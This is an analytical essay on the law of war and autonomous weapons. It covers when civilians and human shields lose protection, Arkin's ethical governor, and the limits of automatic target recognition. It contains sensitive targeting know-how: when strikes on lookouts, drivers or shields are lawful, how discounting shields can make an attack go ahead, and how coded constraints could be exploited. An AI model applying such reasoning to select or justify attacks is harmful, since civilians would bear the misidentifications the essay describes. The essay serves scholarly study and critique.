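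Attackers can exploit such a rule too, because it applies only if they know they are targeting a child. After seven minors died in a column that his government bombed in 2025, Petro said it had not known any were there, according to Colombia One's *Colombia Controversy Over Seven Minors Killed in Bombings Ordered by Petro* (2025). The rule will seldom stop a force that doesn't look for children, or a weapon without an age detector. Forbidding fire at anyone who *may* be a child removes the incentive not to look, because attackers must then hold fire when they don't know, but it would rule out most strikes on hidden camps.

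The second rule in the table seems the best compromise for a ground robot or a drone that can see individuals. An armed group would gain less by giving rifles to children, because the machine could still fire to stop them from killing someone. The group could still use children as lookouts, as the Taliban used the girl with the goats. An army can accept this more easily if the fighters a lookout summons find only a robot.

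## When does a civilian or a human shield lose protection, and can an observer tell?

The girl who reported the position of Paul Scharre's team was acting as a lookout, which is one way for a civilian to take a direct part in hostilities. Treaties use that phrase to determine which civilians an enemy may attack and for how long, but they don't define it. The ICRC consulted 40 to 50 legal experts over five years about its meaning, then published its own answer in *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (Melzer, 2009). The guidance is not legally binding, and many of the experts disputed it.

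### Three tests for an act

Under the guidance, a civilian takes a direct part in hostilities only by doing something that passes all three of these tests:

1. Threshold of harm: the act is likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects from attack. The harm need not actually happen, so a sniper who misses still passes.
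2. Direct causation: the act would cause that harm in one causal step, or is an integral part of a specific, coordinated operation that would.
3. Belligerent nexus, or link to the conflict: the purpose of the act is to cause the harm in support of one party and to the detriment of another.

The causation test excludes most of what civilians do for a war. An army can't fight without ammunition, but a factory worker who makes it only builds up the army's capacity to do harm, since someone else has to fire it. Distance and delay don't matter in themselves. Burying a bomb in a road meets the test even if the bomb goes off days later, but cooking for troops doesn't, even at the front.

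The nexus test concerns the purpose of the act, not the person's feelings about it, so someone an armed group forces to fight can still lose protection. Melzer makes exceptions for extreme cases, such as a driver who doesn't know his vehicle contains a remote-controlled bomb.

Civilians' purpose can still be hard to see. From the air, refugees blocking a road that government troops need could look the same as villagers blocking it so that insurgents can escape. The refugees are not taking part in hostilities, however much they delay the troops, but the villagers probably are.

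### A lookout, a driver, a bomber and a farmer

A lookout at an ambush takes a direct part in hostilities even if there are several other lookouts and the ambush would have worked without him. Recognising a lookout is harder than settling his legal status. The Department of Defense's *DoD Law of War Manual* (2015) reproduces an example from a card that American soldiers carried in Iraq in 2003. A unit comes under fire, a young woman appears to point to where other troops are hiding, and the enemy then fires at those places. The card's instruction is to shoot. Pointing alone could mean many things, so much of the evidence that she is helping the enemy comes from the fire that follows.

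A driver who delivers ammunition to a firing position at the front almost certainly takes a direct part. One who takes it from a factory to a port does not. His truck is a lawful target anyway, but the attacker must count his probable death as harm to a civilian. The truck and its load may be identical in both cases, so an observer has to know where it is going. In 2007 a US military commission found that Salim Hamdan had taken a direct part by driving two surface-to-air missiles towards a battle in Afghanistan. It relied on the missiles, his direction and the nearby fighting, but also on his previous deliveries. (A court later reversed the decision on other grounds.)

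Planting a bomb passes all three tests. Melzer says that assembling and storing one in a workshop generally does not, because it resembles factory work. The Department of Defense disagrees about assembly that happens close to the bomb's use in time or place.

A farmer who fights at night takes a direct part in hostilities while he is attacking and while he travels there and back. His status the next day is disputed.

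### When does protection return?

According to Melzer, the farmer regains protection once he hides his weapon and returns to other work, and loses it again when he next sets out to attack. Lawyers call this the revolving door. If he goes out two nights a week for four hours each time, an enemy may lawfully attack him for 8 of the week's 168 hours, or about 5%.

Melzer calls the revolving door "an integral part, not a malfunction" of the law. His main reason is that soldiers can't reliably establish that a man who is now ploughing has attacked them repeatedly and intends to do it again, so a rule that depended on this would lead them to kill the wrong people.

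The Department of Defense rejects the "revolving door" and holds that someone with a pattern of taking part stays a lawful target between attacks. It reasons that he would otherwise be safer than a regular soldier, whom the enemy may attack while he sleeps. Someone who took part once and has stopped for good must not be attacked. In 2006 Israel's Supreme Court accepted both points and held that the many cases in between must be examined individually.

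To address the complaint about fairness where fighters are organised, Melzer proposes that anyone with a continuous combat function, meaning a lasting role in an armed group that involves direct participation in hostilities, is no longer a civilian. The enemy may attack him at any time until he gives up the role, even if he has trained for it but not yet fought. Recruiters, financiers and weapons smugglers remain civilians unless they also fight. So the farmer is a target for all 168 hours of the week if he belongs to the group's fighting force, but for only eight if he joins in now and then on his own account.

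The American category is wider because it covers people whose work for an armed group resembles that of an army's support troops, so it could include a mechanic whom Melzer would protect. The Department of Defense lists possible signs of membership, such as using a safe house or travelling with members in remote areas. It also expects people who leave a group to show this clearly, for example by joining a reconciliation programme, whereas Melzer requires only a lasting return to civilian life. A targeting system that followed the American approach would in effect apply the persistence assumption to membership, so a man who had quietly gone home could stay on its list for years.

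Melzer seems right about the evidence, and the Pentagon seems right about the unfairness. Melzer's rule for occasional fighters suits a machine better than the American approach, because it depends on what the person is doing now. But his category for organised fighters requires knowing much the same history of the person as the American approach does.

### The military critics

*Deconstructing Direct Participation in Hostilities* (Schmitt, 2010) gives the fullest military-law critique of the three tests. Michael Schmitt, who had taken part in the ICRC's meetings, found "serious shortcomings with respect to both law and military common sense".

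Schmitt objects that the tests count harm to the enemy but not benefit to one's own side. Recruiting suicide bombers or buying materials for their vests does the enemy no immediate harm. He would count such acts if they could be linked to specific operations, or types of operation, in the fairly near future.

Schmitt also finds the "one causal step" requirement confusing. Battlefield intelligence undoubtedly counts as direct participation, but someone may have to combine it with other reports, analyse it and send it to the troops before it has any effect. Melzer's alternative condition, that the act be an integral part of a coordinated operation, weakens this objection because it covers tactical intelligence. Schmitt praises that condition, though he thinks it should cover more.

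Schmitt's complaint about bomb-making is harder to answer. He thinks that assembling an improvised bomb is clearly direct participation, and the ICRC's experts were divided on it. Melzer would count preparing a bomb for a specific attack, so the disagreement is over bombs stockpiled without a specific attack in mind. The comparison with a munitions factory is strained, because an insurgent workshop may be a short drive from the road where its bombs will go off.

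Schmitt also rejects continuous combat function as the test of membership. The Department of Defense quotes a State Department lawyer who said that the people who run operations considered the guidance "too rigid and complex".

If states accept these criticisms, whether a civilian loses protection will depend more on facts that a weapon's sensors can't detect. Someone buying wire and batteries looks like any other customer. Case-by-case judgement, which the United States prefers, also requires people who can make it. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force and abolished "civilian environment teams", which were meant to help limit harm to civilians.

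### Three kinds of human shield

People use the term "human shield" for civilians in three quite different positions.

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US War Manual Clarifies Rules on Human Shields*, Islamic State used human shields, some of them coerced, against American air strikes in the battles for Mosul in Iraq and Manbij in Syria. When its fighters left Manbij in August 2016, they put civilians in their vehicles, and the US-led coalition tracked the convoy without bombing it.

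Some human shields volunteer. In November 2006 the Israeli army warned Mohammed Baroud, a militant commander in northern Gaza, that it was about to bomb his house. Hundreds of people crowded into the building and onto its roof, and Israel called off the strike.

Many more civilians are simply near a target. In March 2017 an American aircraft bombed a building in Mosul to kill two snipers. At least 105 civilians died, most of whom had been sheltering on the lower floors. US military investigators attributed most of the deaths to explosives that Islamic State had put in the building, and found that neither the coalition nor the Iraqi troops nearby had known the civilians were there.

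In their 2020 history *Human Shields*, Neve Gordon and Nicola Perugini call people in this last position proximate shields. They argue that armies increasingly apply the label to civilians who are merely trapped near the fighting, and that this shifts the blame for their deaths from the attacker to the defender. The label is misleading for the families in Mosul, who had chosen the building for shelter. Maya Brehm sees a similar danger in clearing civilians from an area so that autonomous weapons can operate there. In the Article 36 note, she warns that anyone who remains may have to prove that they are not a target.

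### Do voluntary shields take a direct part?

The ICRC's experts agreed that coerced shields do not take a direct part in hostilities, but they disagreed about volunteers. Melzer distinguishes volunteers who physically obstruct an attack from those who are only a legal obstacle to it. In one example from the meetings, a woman spread her robe in front of two fighters so that they could shoot from behind her. She physically obstructed the soldiers trying to fire back, so she may have been taking a direct part. The crowd on Baroud's roof could not stop a bomb and deterred the attack only because killing so many civilians might have been unlawful, so on Melzer's view its members kept their protection.

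Some experts would also count legal obstacles. Melzer replies that if shields pose a legal obstacle, attackers must already regard them as protected. His answer is neat but not decisive, because his opponents argue that attackers should stop regarding shields as protected.

Just Security's *Human Shields in the (Updated) Dept of Defense’s Law of War Manual* takes a narrower view and would also require the physical obstruction to be an integral part of an operation likely to directly cause serious harm.

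The American position is unclear. Just Security reads the December 2016 edition of the manual as saying that voluntary shields sometimes take a direct part in hostilities, and notes that the general section on direct participation never mentions shielding. But Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Jennifer O'Connor, then the Pentagon's general counsel, wrote that neither voluntary nor involuntary shields would count as direct participants.

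### Do their deaths count in full?

The law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Civilians who are taking a direct part in hostilities don't count in that comparison. There is a further dispute about whether the death of a voluntary human shield who isn't taking a direct part counts as much as any other civilian's.

The first edition of the US manual, in June 2015, seemed to say that harm to any kind of human shield could never make an attack unlawful. After heavy criticism, the 2016 edition said that such harm could, but that when shields are voluntary, an attacker may take into account the defender's responsibility for using them.

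Suppose a commander judges that destroying a house would justify up to 10 civilian deaths, and 20 people are standing on the roof. (The law sets no such number.)

| How the attacker counts them | Deaths in the comparison | May the attack go ahead? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In full | 20 | No |
| Voluntary shields at half weight | 10 | Yes |
| Voluntary shields as direct participants | 0 | Yes |

All 20 people would probably die whichever method the commander used. If gunmen had forced six of them onto the roof, the two lower figures would also be wrong, and the attacker might have no way of finding out.

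Just Security argues that the law compares only civilian harm with military advantage, and that the defender's wrongdoing changes neither. A defender's responsibility for using shields does not remove the attacker's responsibility for killing them. The law also counts only "concrete and direct" advantages. Discouraging future shielding, which supporters of giving less weight to harm to shields might cite as a benefit, is too speculative to qualify.

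The practical argument against a discount is even better. Janina Dill, a political scientist cited by Just Security, points out that attackers often can't know whether people are in a place by choice and in order to shield it. Some experts would therefore allow a discount only where there is decisive evidence that the shields are volunteers. Since there almost never is, attackers would in practice have to count everyone in full. This seems right. It was hard to reconcile with the 2016 manual, which did not accept that attackers must presume people to be civilians when in doubt. The Pentagon revised that section in July 2023, according to the Lieber Institute's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023).

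### What an observer would need to know

The table sorts the evidence for each status by how an observer could get it.

| Status | What a camera may show | What takes history or other intelligence | What takes knowledge of purpose or motive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fighter with a continuous combat function | A uniform or certain weapons, if he has them | His past attacks, his role in the group, whether he has left | Usually nothing more |
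| Lookout | A person watching, pointing or using a phone | Who receives the information, whether an attack is under way | Whether he means to help the attack |
| Ammunition driver | The truck, its direction, perhaps the load | The destination and who will use the load | Whether he knows what he is carrying |
| Bomb planter | Digging, perhaps the bomb itself | Earlier bombs on that road, local farming habits | Little, if the bomb is visible |
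| Farmer between attacks | Farm work | His past attacks, whether he belongs to a group | On the American view, whether he has stopped for good |
| Coerced shield | People close to fighters, perhaps at gunpoint | How they got there | Whether they are there against their will |
| Voluntary shield | A crowd at a target | Who asked them to come, whether anyone threatened them | Whether they came to protect the target |
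| Nearby civilian | People, if they are outdoors | Whether they live or shelter there | Whether they have any wish to shield the target |

An observer with a camera can mostly settle only the bomb planter's case, and only if the bomb is in view. The ICRC's experts almost all agreed that nobody can reliably determine a civilian's motives during an operation, so Melzer bases the nexus test on the apparent purpose of the act. That helps with lookouts and drivers, but much less with voluntary shields, because they are defined by their choice to protect the target.

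Human observers have the same gaps in their knowledge, though soldiers on the ground can ask questions. A machine that had recorded a road for six months might have better information about a farmer's routine than a patrol that arrived last week, provided it hadn't confused him with someone else.

### Waiting for a hostile act

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* proposes that, when fighters don't wear uniforms, a weapon should hold fire until someone does something hostile. This rule makes most of the distinctions in the table unnecessary. The weapon may attack that person only while the hostile act lasts, so the decision to attack doesn't depend on who belongs to which group or what the farmer did last night. Shields of every kind are safe from deliberate attack as long as they do nothing violent themselves.

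The article acknowledges that the rule misses people whose hostile acts don't look hostile, including lookouts, bomb planters and people who carry supplies to combat units. Sparing a bomb planter can lead to deaths, but shooting on suspicion could lead to more. If one in 50 people digging beside a road at night were planting a bomb that would kill two people, shooting all 50 would kill 49 innocent people to save two. If the weapon can report the spot to a bomb-disposal team, that is better than either shooting or doing nothing.

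The rule can also lead a machine to target the wrong people. Melzer points out that a civilian who uses necessary force against soldiers who are looting, raping or murdering is not taking part in hostilities. Yet a machine following the rule would treat a shopkeeper as a target if he aimed a rifle at a soldier who was robbing him. According to the article, mistakes are unlikely once a machine has established that someone is aiming a gun at friendly soldiers or protected people. Cases like the shopkeeper's may be rare in a firefight, but they are more likely in a town where the police have gone and people keep guns at home.

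A hostile act also does not determine whether an attack on the person would be lawful. The snipers in Mosul were hostile, and a weapon following this rule could have selected them correctly, but it would still have needed to identify who was on the floors below.

The main drawback is that the enemy often gets the first shot. This matters most when the robot is protecting other people, as at the checkpoint. The army also gives up using the robot for some attacks that the law allows, such as a strike on a commander asleep in a farmhouse. It would probably still make those attacks by other means, so someone would still have to judge whether the man in the farmhouse was a commander and who else was asleep there.

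## How does an "ethical governor" represent a battlefield?

A person can follow a rule like "hold fire until someone does something hostile" as it stands, but software needs the rule broken into conditions it can test. The best-known attempt to do this for the law of war is the ethical governor, which Ronald Arkin and his team built at the Georgia Institute of Technology. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), his final report to the US Army on a three-year project, described the aim as an artificial "conscience" for robots. The name "governor" comes from the device James Watt used to keep a steam engine's speed within limits.

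### From a proposed shot to a decision

A separate part of the robot looks for targets and proposes attacks, and the governor sits between that part and the weapons. The governor first turns incoming information into short statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" (the area where the mission allows attacks). It then tests these statements against a list of constraints.

Before any of this, a commander must have authorised lethal force, there must be a military need for it, and someone must have accepted responsibility. The governor then asks four questions:

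1. Is the identification certain enough? The robot's perception software gives each possible target a label, such as "combatant", and a certainty λ. This must reach a threshold τ that people set before the mission.
2. Does any forbidding constraint apply? If even one does, the governor blocks the attack.
3. Does any obligating constraint apply? At least one must, because the governor also blocks attacks that nothing requires.
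4. Is the expected harm to bystanders acceptable for a target of this importance?

In symbols, with $F$ for forbidding constraints, $O$ for obligating ones and $H$ for acceptable harm:

$\text{release} \leftrightarrow (\lambda \geq \tau) \land \lnot(F_1 \lor \dots \lor F_m) \land (O_1 \lor \dots \lor O_n) \land H$

The third question makes the governor more restrictive than the law, which permits attacks on lawful targets but seldom requires them. Even if a robot had labelled the girl with the goats a lawful target, the governor would have blocked the shot unless someone had written a constraint requiring attacks on scouts.

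### One constraint and one cemetery

Arkin's team stored each constraint as a record with a few fields. This one protects cultural sites:

| Field | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Brief description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | No attacks on cultural property, such as buildings for religion, art or science |
| Activity | Active |
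| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

"Discriminated" here means identified as an enemy. The software uses the type, the activity field and the logical form to reach a decision. The origin and the descriptions let it tell people why it allowed or blocked an attack.

In one simulation, a drone patrols an area with two kill zones and finds enemy fighters attending a funeral in a cemetery inside one of them. The part of the drone that proposes attacks is set to go after every enemy it identifies, so it proposes attacking them. The governor generates four statements: the target is identified, it is a group of soldiers, it is inside the kill zone, and it is near a cultural landmark. The first and last together meet the constraint's logical condition, so the governor blocks the attack. The drone resumes its patrol, and the planning software receives the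 reason for the block.

That is a good result, but the governor never represented the funeral. If the fighters walked a kilometre down the road behind the coffin and were still in the kill zone, the constraint would no longer apply. If the mission's rules required attacks on groups of soldiers, the governor would then move on to estimating harm. A human observer might take the funeral as a reason to check for families among the fighters.

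The coded rule also differs from the law it came from because it protects any enemy who stands near a cultural site, not just the site itself, and a programmer has to decide how near. An enemy who discovered this could avoid attack by meeting in cemeteries.

Changing a constraint that encodes the law of war takes special "two-key" permission, but the activity field also lets operators switch constraints off. This override leaves the final decision to people. In an online survey for the same project, however, 59% of respondents thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical. The typical respondent was a young American or Western European man who liked robots, so the survey doesn't measure public opinion.

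### What the governor received and what it worked out

In Arkin's other main scenario, an enemy convoy is near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. This table covers both scenarios.

| Fact | Source |
| --- | --- |
| These people or vehicles are enemy forces | Given |
| This place is a cemetery, that one a hospital | Given |
| Many people live in the apartment building | Given |
| The target's importance, from 1 to 5 | Given |
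| How far each weapon's effects reach | Given, with invented figures |
| The target is in the kill zone, or near the cemetery | Worked out from positions |
| A constraint forbids or requires the attack | Worked out by logic |
| The harm a bomb would do from each release point | Worked out from positions and weapon effects |
| The release point that does the least harm | Worked out by search |

The governor used only geometry, logic and arithmetic to work things out. Any fact that might take understanding to establish was supplied to it as input. Arkin's team acknowledged this, calling accurate identification in the fog of war a major assumption of the research.

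Even the calculation involved a moral choice. The software starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target, in this case a 500-pound bomb with a 90% chance of success. It finds the release point that does the least harm, and tries a weaker weapon only if that harm is too great. The convoy's importance was 2 out of 5, which allowed a low level of harm to bystanders. The governor therefore approved a release point that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

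The governor never compared the bomb with the drone's four Hellfire missiles. Each missile had a 20% chance of success but endangered bystanders only within 20 feet, against 2,000 feet for the bomb. If the missiles' chances were independent, firing all four would have had about a 59% chance of success. Someone has to decide whether the bomb's extra 31 percentage points justify the risk to the taxi, and the programmers did so, perhaps without noticing, when they chose the order of the search.

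A missing fact can make the governor either more or less cautious. If the drone can't identify the fighters, its certainty falls below the threshold and it holds fire. But if its map omits the cemetery, the prohibition isn't triggered and the attack can go ahead. This is a closed-world assumption, which treats anything the system has no record of as false or absent. The threshold applies only to certainty about the target, not about what else might be there. A governor using the database behind the Minab strike would have found a record of a naval base but none of a school.

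### Who supplies the labels?

Klincewicz uses the term "representation problem" for the difficulty of getting from the world to such labels. In Dennett's story about the robots and the bomb, the symbol "wagon" already refers to the wagon, and Arkin's convoy scenario also starts with symbols that refer to the right things. Klincewicz argues that Arkin's description of the drone as able to "encounter", "discriminate" and "identify" the convoy hides the representation problem, and that describing it as able to "assess" and "determine" what is permissible hides the frame problem.

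If a target has surrendered or is wounded, the governor's algorithm treats him as a noncombatant and notifies friendly forces to take him prisoner. This step is a few lines of code, but something must first decide that the label "surrendered" applies. Almost everything that Robert Sparrow found hard about surrender lies in that earlier decision.

The computer scientist Noel Sharkey, who debated Arkin for years, made a similar argument. He held that sensors might detect that something is a human being, but that no programmer has a definition of "civilian" precise enough to put into code.

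Fleischman, in *Why We Should Not Build Autonomous Robotic Weapons*, goes further and concludes that an ethical governor is impossible. He relies on the logician Arthur Prior's argument that a formal system for all of moral reasoning would need a complete description of the relevant rules and of the situation. But soldiers don't have a complete description either, and the law judges them on the information reasonably available. The two scholars from whom Fleischman takes the argument thought important parts of ethics might still be formalised for a specific context, but he answers that combat is too fluid to count as one. The fluidity of combat is a good reason to doubt that a governor could handle combat in general, but it doesn't rule out a useful check on some attacks.

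Fleischman also describes a labeling error that may have contributed to the Vincennes shooting down an airliner in 1988. According to him, the system that combined radar data from three American ships gave the airliner a tag that had belonged, within the previous hour, to a friendly fighter coming in to land. He considers this one of the main reasons the ship's crew thought the airliner was descending.

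Arkin cites the same disaster in favour of robots, which need not force new information to fit existing assumptions. Both arguments could be right, because software would not have predicted an attack just because the ship was in a battle, but it would have accepted the wrong tag unless someone had programmed it to compare the tag with the aircraft's recorded climb.

### Arkin's replies

Arkin concedes more than his critics sometimes suggest. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he calls the prototype "baby-steps" and lists recognising people who are hors de combat among the "profound technological challenges". He supports a moratorium on deploying such weapons until they meet international standards. He thinks a robot has to be more ethical than the soldiers it would fight beside, but not perfectly ethical.

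One of his replies is that a robot can take the risk of holding fire when in doubt. The governor's threshold implements this, and the design also lets the robot try to reduce the uncertainty, for example by moving closer for a better view. As with the toy rifle, though, neither measure helps when the software assigns high confidence to a wrong judgment.

Arkin (2015) also proposes limiting robots to narrow missions, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding the perimeter of a demilitarised zone. Robots would work alongside soldiers, and only in high-intensity wars between states, where they would meet fewer civilians than in a counterinsurgency. He calls this "bounded morality", meaning that the system has to meet moral standards only in the situations its designers built it for.

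A demilitarised zone fits this description fairly well, although defectors sometimes cross the one in Korea. Room clearing doesn't fit it, because a room can contain a family, a wounded fighter or a shopkeeper with a gun. A mission can be short and simple to describe but still depend on facts that nobody listed. Arkin also excludes counterinsurgencies, which provide most of the cases that the understanding objection relies on, such as the checkpoints in Iraq and the villages in Afghanistan.

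His third reply is about how soldiers actually behave. Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, draws on a 2006 US Army report on soldiers and marines in Iraq:

- About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants, by needlessly damaging property or by hitting or kicking someone.
- 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents.
- When asked if they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant, 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not say that they would.

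Those with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat people. A robot has no anger, so it could plausibly mistreat people less often. But the figures concern cruelty and indifference, and they don't measure how often soldiers who are trying to obey the law mistake a civilian for a fighter. The crews who misread the scenes in Kabul and Uruzgan made that mistake, and a governor that received their labels would have made it too.

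The record of misconduct also supports putting a governor on weapons that people control. Arkin himself suggests ethical advisory systems for soldiers. A governor that could block a soldier's shot would prevent some revenge killings without leaving target identification to a machine.

### A robot that simulated consequences

Arkin's governor estimates the effects of a bomb, but otherwise mostly checks statements about the present. In 2014 the roboticist Alan Winfield and his colleagues in Bristol built a robot that predicted what would happen next. They used small wheeled robots, some of which stood in for humans, and marked an area of the floor as a hole. Every half-second the "ethical" robot simulated about 30 possible moves, looking ten seconds ahead, and chose the one with the best outcome. When a single "human" headed for the hole, the robot moved to block its path.

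The team then sent two "humans" towards the hole at once. The robot saved neither in 14 of 33 trials, and at least one, occasionally both, in the other 19. It often failed because it chose again every half-second which one to save. A slight change in position could make the other "human" seem the better choice, so the robot turned back and lost time.

Winfield's robot was paralysed because it kept getting different answers, though it finished each search easily, whereas the robot in Dennett's story can't finish its search. A programmer could fix Winfield's robot by making it stick to its first choice for a few seconds, but it would then react more slowly if that choice turned out to be wrong. If a weapon that attacks only when something requires it dithered, it would usually shoot nobody, but a robot guarding a crowd at a checkpoint could fail as Winfield's did.

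Winfield's team supplied the labels here too, so the robot didn't have to work out which objects counted as humans or that the hole was dangerous.

### Later designs

In *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles*, Brutzman, Davis and colleagues objected that earlier approaches to robot ethics were either highly abstract or tied to one robot's architecture. Their group instead writes the constraints into the mission orders. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* describes formal orders that contain both the task and the limits on it. Software can check these orders for logical validity, and many kinds of robot can carry them out. The check might find that the orders send a vessel to attack in an area where they also forbid firing, but it can't show that a contact labelled hostile is hostile. According to the project, telling friend, foe and neutral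 apart is much simpler at sea than on land, which makes the sea a sensible place to start.

Some roboticists now combine written rules with learned systems. One proposed governor for robot arms uses deep learning to estimate ethical risk, while symbolic rules can override the robot's controller in real time. In a weapon, a learned system might supply labels that no programmer could define. But any formal proof would cover only the rules. A proof that a weapon never fires at a person labelled "civilian" would still hold if the weapon fired at a civilian whom the learned system had labelled "combatant". Published tests of such a combination on weapons are hard to find.

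Arkin has returned to the subject with funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, which he wrote with Wagner and other colleagues, proposes a score for how ready a weapon is for a given mission. For legal responsibility, 0 means the proposed use is illegal, 1 means it just meets the legal minimum, and higher numbers mean it does better than that. Added letters mark conduct beyond what the law requires, such as deliberately reducing harm to civilians or helping with hard choices like how to respond to child soldiers.

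To calculate the score, testers would first rate the difficulty of the mission and the weapon's capabilities, then run many simulated variations and record what the weapon did. They would measure both how well it senses targets and how it reasons, which would address part of the representation problem. But the paper reports no scores, and its worked example is the old convoy scenario, which still begins after the drone has identified the convoy.

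## What happens when a target-recognition system meets something it was not trained on?

The ethical governor runs only after automatic target recognition software has identified a shape in the sensor data as an enemy convoy. This software assigns labels such as "tank" to what the sensors detect. Its designers train it on a fixed list of labels, but a battlefield contains many things that aren't on the list.

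### From radar echo to label

Much of the public research uses synthetic aperture radar, in which a moving aircraft or satellite combines many echoes into one image of the ground. It works at night and through cloud, but *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) describes the images as noisy and geometrically distorted, so that only a trained viewer can tell similar images apart.

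Recognition typically takes four steps:

1. A detector searches the image for anything that might be a vehicle and cuts out a small square around it.
2. A neural network converts the square into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called features.
3. The last layer of the network uses the features to give each label a score.
4. A formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities, and the label with the highest probability becomes the answer.

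### A world with three vehicles

The closed-world assumption, which made Arkin's governor treat an unmapped cemetery as absent, comes from database research. Reiter (1977) summarised it in *On Closed World Data Bases* as "everything that you don't know to be true may be assumed false". If an airline's database has no entry for a flight from Vancouver to Toulouse, a program can conclude that there isn't one, and nobody has to list all the flights that don't exist. Reiter stressed that this presumes total knowledge of the subject, which an airline has of its own flights but an army doesn't have of a town.

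The assumption can also produce contradictions. To adapt one of Reiter's examples, suppose a database records that a commander is in one of two houses, but not which. The program can't prove that he is in the first house, so it assumes he isn't. It assumes the same about the second house, and the two assumptions together contradict the record.

*AI Autonomy* points out that classical machine learning makes the closed-world assumption too, because it expects every class it meets in use to have appeared in training. In a classifier, the assumption is built into the softmax formula:

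$p_i = \dfrac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$

Here $z_i$ is the score for label $i$, and $K$ is the number of labels. The probabilities of these labels always add up to 1, so no probability is left for "none of these".

Suppose a classifier has the labels tank, truck and bus, and its sensor picks up an ambulance.

| Label | Score $z$ | $e^z$ | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
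| Tank | 4 | 54.6 | 93.6% |
| Truck | 1 | 2.7 | 4.7% |
| Bus | 0 | 1.0 | 1.7% |

The 94% reflects only how much higher the network scored "tank" than the two alternatives. Scores of −6, −9 and −10 would also give 94%, even if such low scores meant that the ambulance hardly resembled any of the three. A rule to hold fire below 90% certainty would not protect the ambulance. Adding "ambulance" to the list would fix this case but not others, such as a fire engine or a tractor with a trailer.

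### Adding an answer for "unknown"

Researchers study this problem under two overlapping names. *Physics-Informed Generative Augmentation for Open-Set UAV Classification* (2026) defines open-set recognition as requiring a classifier to reject inputs that belong to none of the classes it has learned. Out-of-distribution detection is the broader task of identifying any input unlike the training data, which can include a known type of tank in conditions the training data didn't cover.

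*Few-Shot Open-Set Hyperspectral Pixel-Wise Classification with Spatial Aware Label Propagation* (2026) traces the formal study of open-set recognition to a 2012 paper by Walter Scheirer and colleagues. OpenMax, an influential early method for neural networks, replaces the softmax layer with one that has an extra output for "unknown".

A simpler method is to average the features of all the tanks in the training data to get a typical tank, and do the same for trucks and buses. The system then flags anything whose features are too far from all three averages.

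Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, tested this method and three others on radar images of ships. They removed one type of ship from the training data, then checked whether the system treated that type as unfamiliar. The table gives the best AUROC for each case. AUROC is the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen unfamiliar ship as stranger than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing would score 50%.

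| Type removed from training | FUSARShip images | OpenSARShip images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cargo ships | 63% | 58% |
| Fishing boats | 66% | 84% |
| Tankers | 88% | 58% |

Unfamiliar tankers were fairly easy to flag in one set of images and hard in the other. Both results overstate how well an army could do, because each is the best result across six pretrained models and four methods, chosen with the correct answers known. An army would have to choose a model and a method before knowing what it would encounter.

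Low confidence was an unreliable sign that a ship was unfamiliar. When the researchers used it to look for unfamiliar tankers in the FUSARShip images, the best model scored 43%, which is worse than guessing. The models tended to be more confident about the tankers than about the ships they had been trained on.

### False alarms and missed novelties

Someone also has to decide how strange an object must be before the system flags it. Take the best result above, 88%, and suppose that the strangeness ratings of familiar and unfamiliar objects follow two bell curves of equal width. The choices are then:

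| Familiar objects wrongly flagged | Unfamiliar objects missed |
| --- | --- |
| 20% | 21% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 1% | 75% |

(The middle row corresponds to a standard measure that *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) defines, the share of unfamiliar images that pass as familiar when the detector accepts 95% of the familiar ones.)

The first row is the best choice for a weapon that does not have to engage every target, though it gives up a fifth of the familiar targets and still misses a fifth of the unfamiliar objects. Commanders expecting a missile attack would be tempted to choose the last row.

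The threshold also depends on the data that engineers used to set it. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, worked with simulated and real radar images of the same ten vehicles. The researchers, most of them at US Navy and Air Force laboratories, trained networks on simulated images with added noise and set a threshold meant to flag 1% of such images. They then tried it on other images, with these results for four networks:

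| Test images | Share flagged as unfamiliar |
| --- | --- |
| Noisy simulated images, as in training | 1–2% |
| Simulated images without the noise | 48–92% |
| Real images from a similar angle | 16–32% |
| Real images from a steeper angle | 82–96% |
| Photographs of small objects, or random noise | 100% |

None of the vehicles in the first four rows was new to the networks. If an army set its threshold on data from one theatre, the system could therefore flag most of what it detects in the next. Operators would probably respond by raising the threshold or ignoring the flags, and either would make them miss more objects that really are new.

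A flag also didn't mean that the label was wrong. The networks classified the noise-free simulated images very accurately despite flagging many of them, and did worse on the real images from a similar angle, which they flagged less often. The network that flagged the most steep-angle images was also the most accurate on them. Rainey and colleagues concluded that novelty detection can't substitute for measuring how well a classifier is working.

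### Recognising the ground instead of the vehicle

According to *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), more than half of the studies in this field still use MSTAR, a 1990s set of radar images of military vehicles. In an early test of novelty detection on MSTAR, *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) trained classifiers on seven of the ten vehicles and held out three. Detection of the held-out vehicles improved significantly with more training examples.

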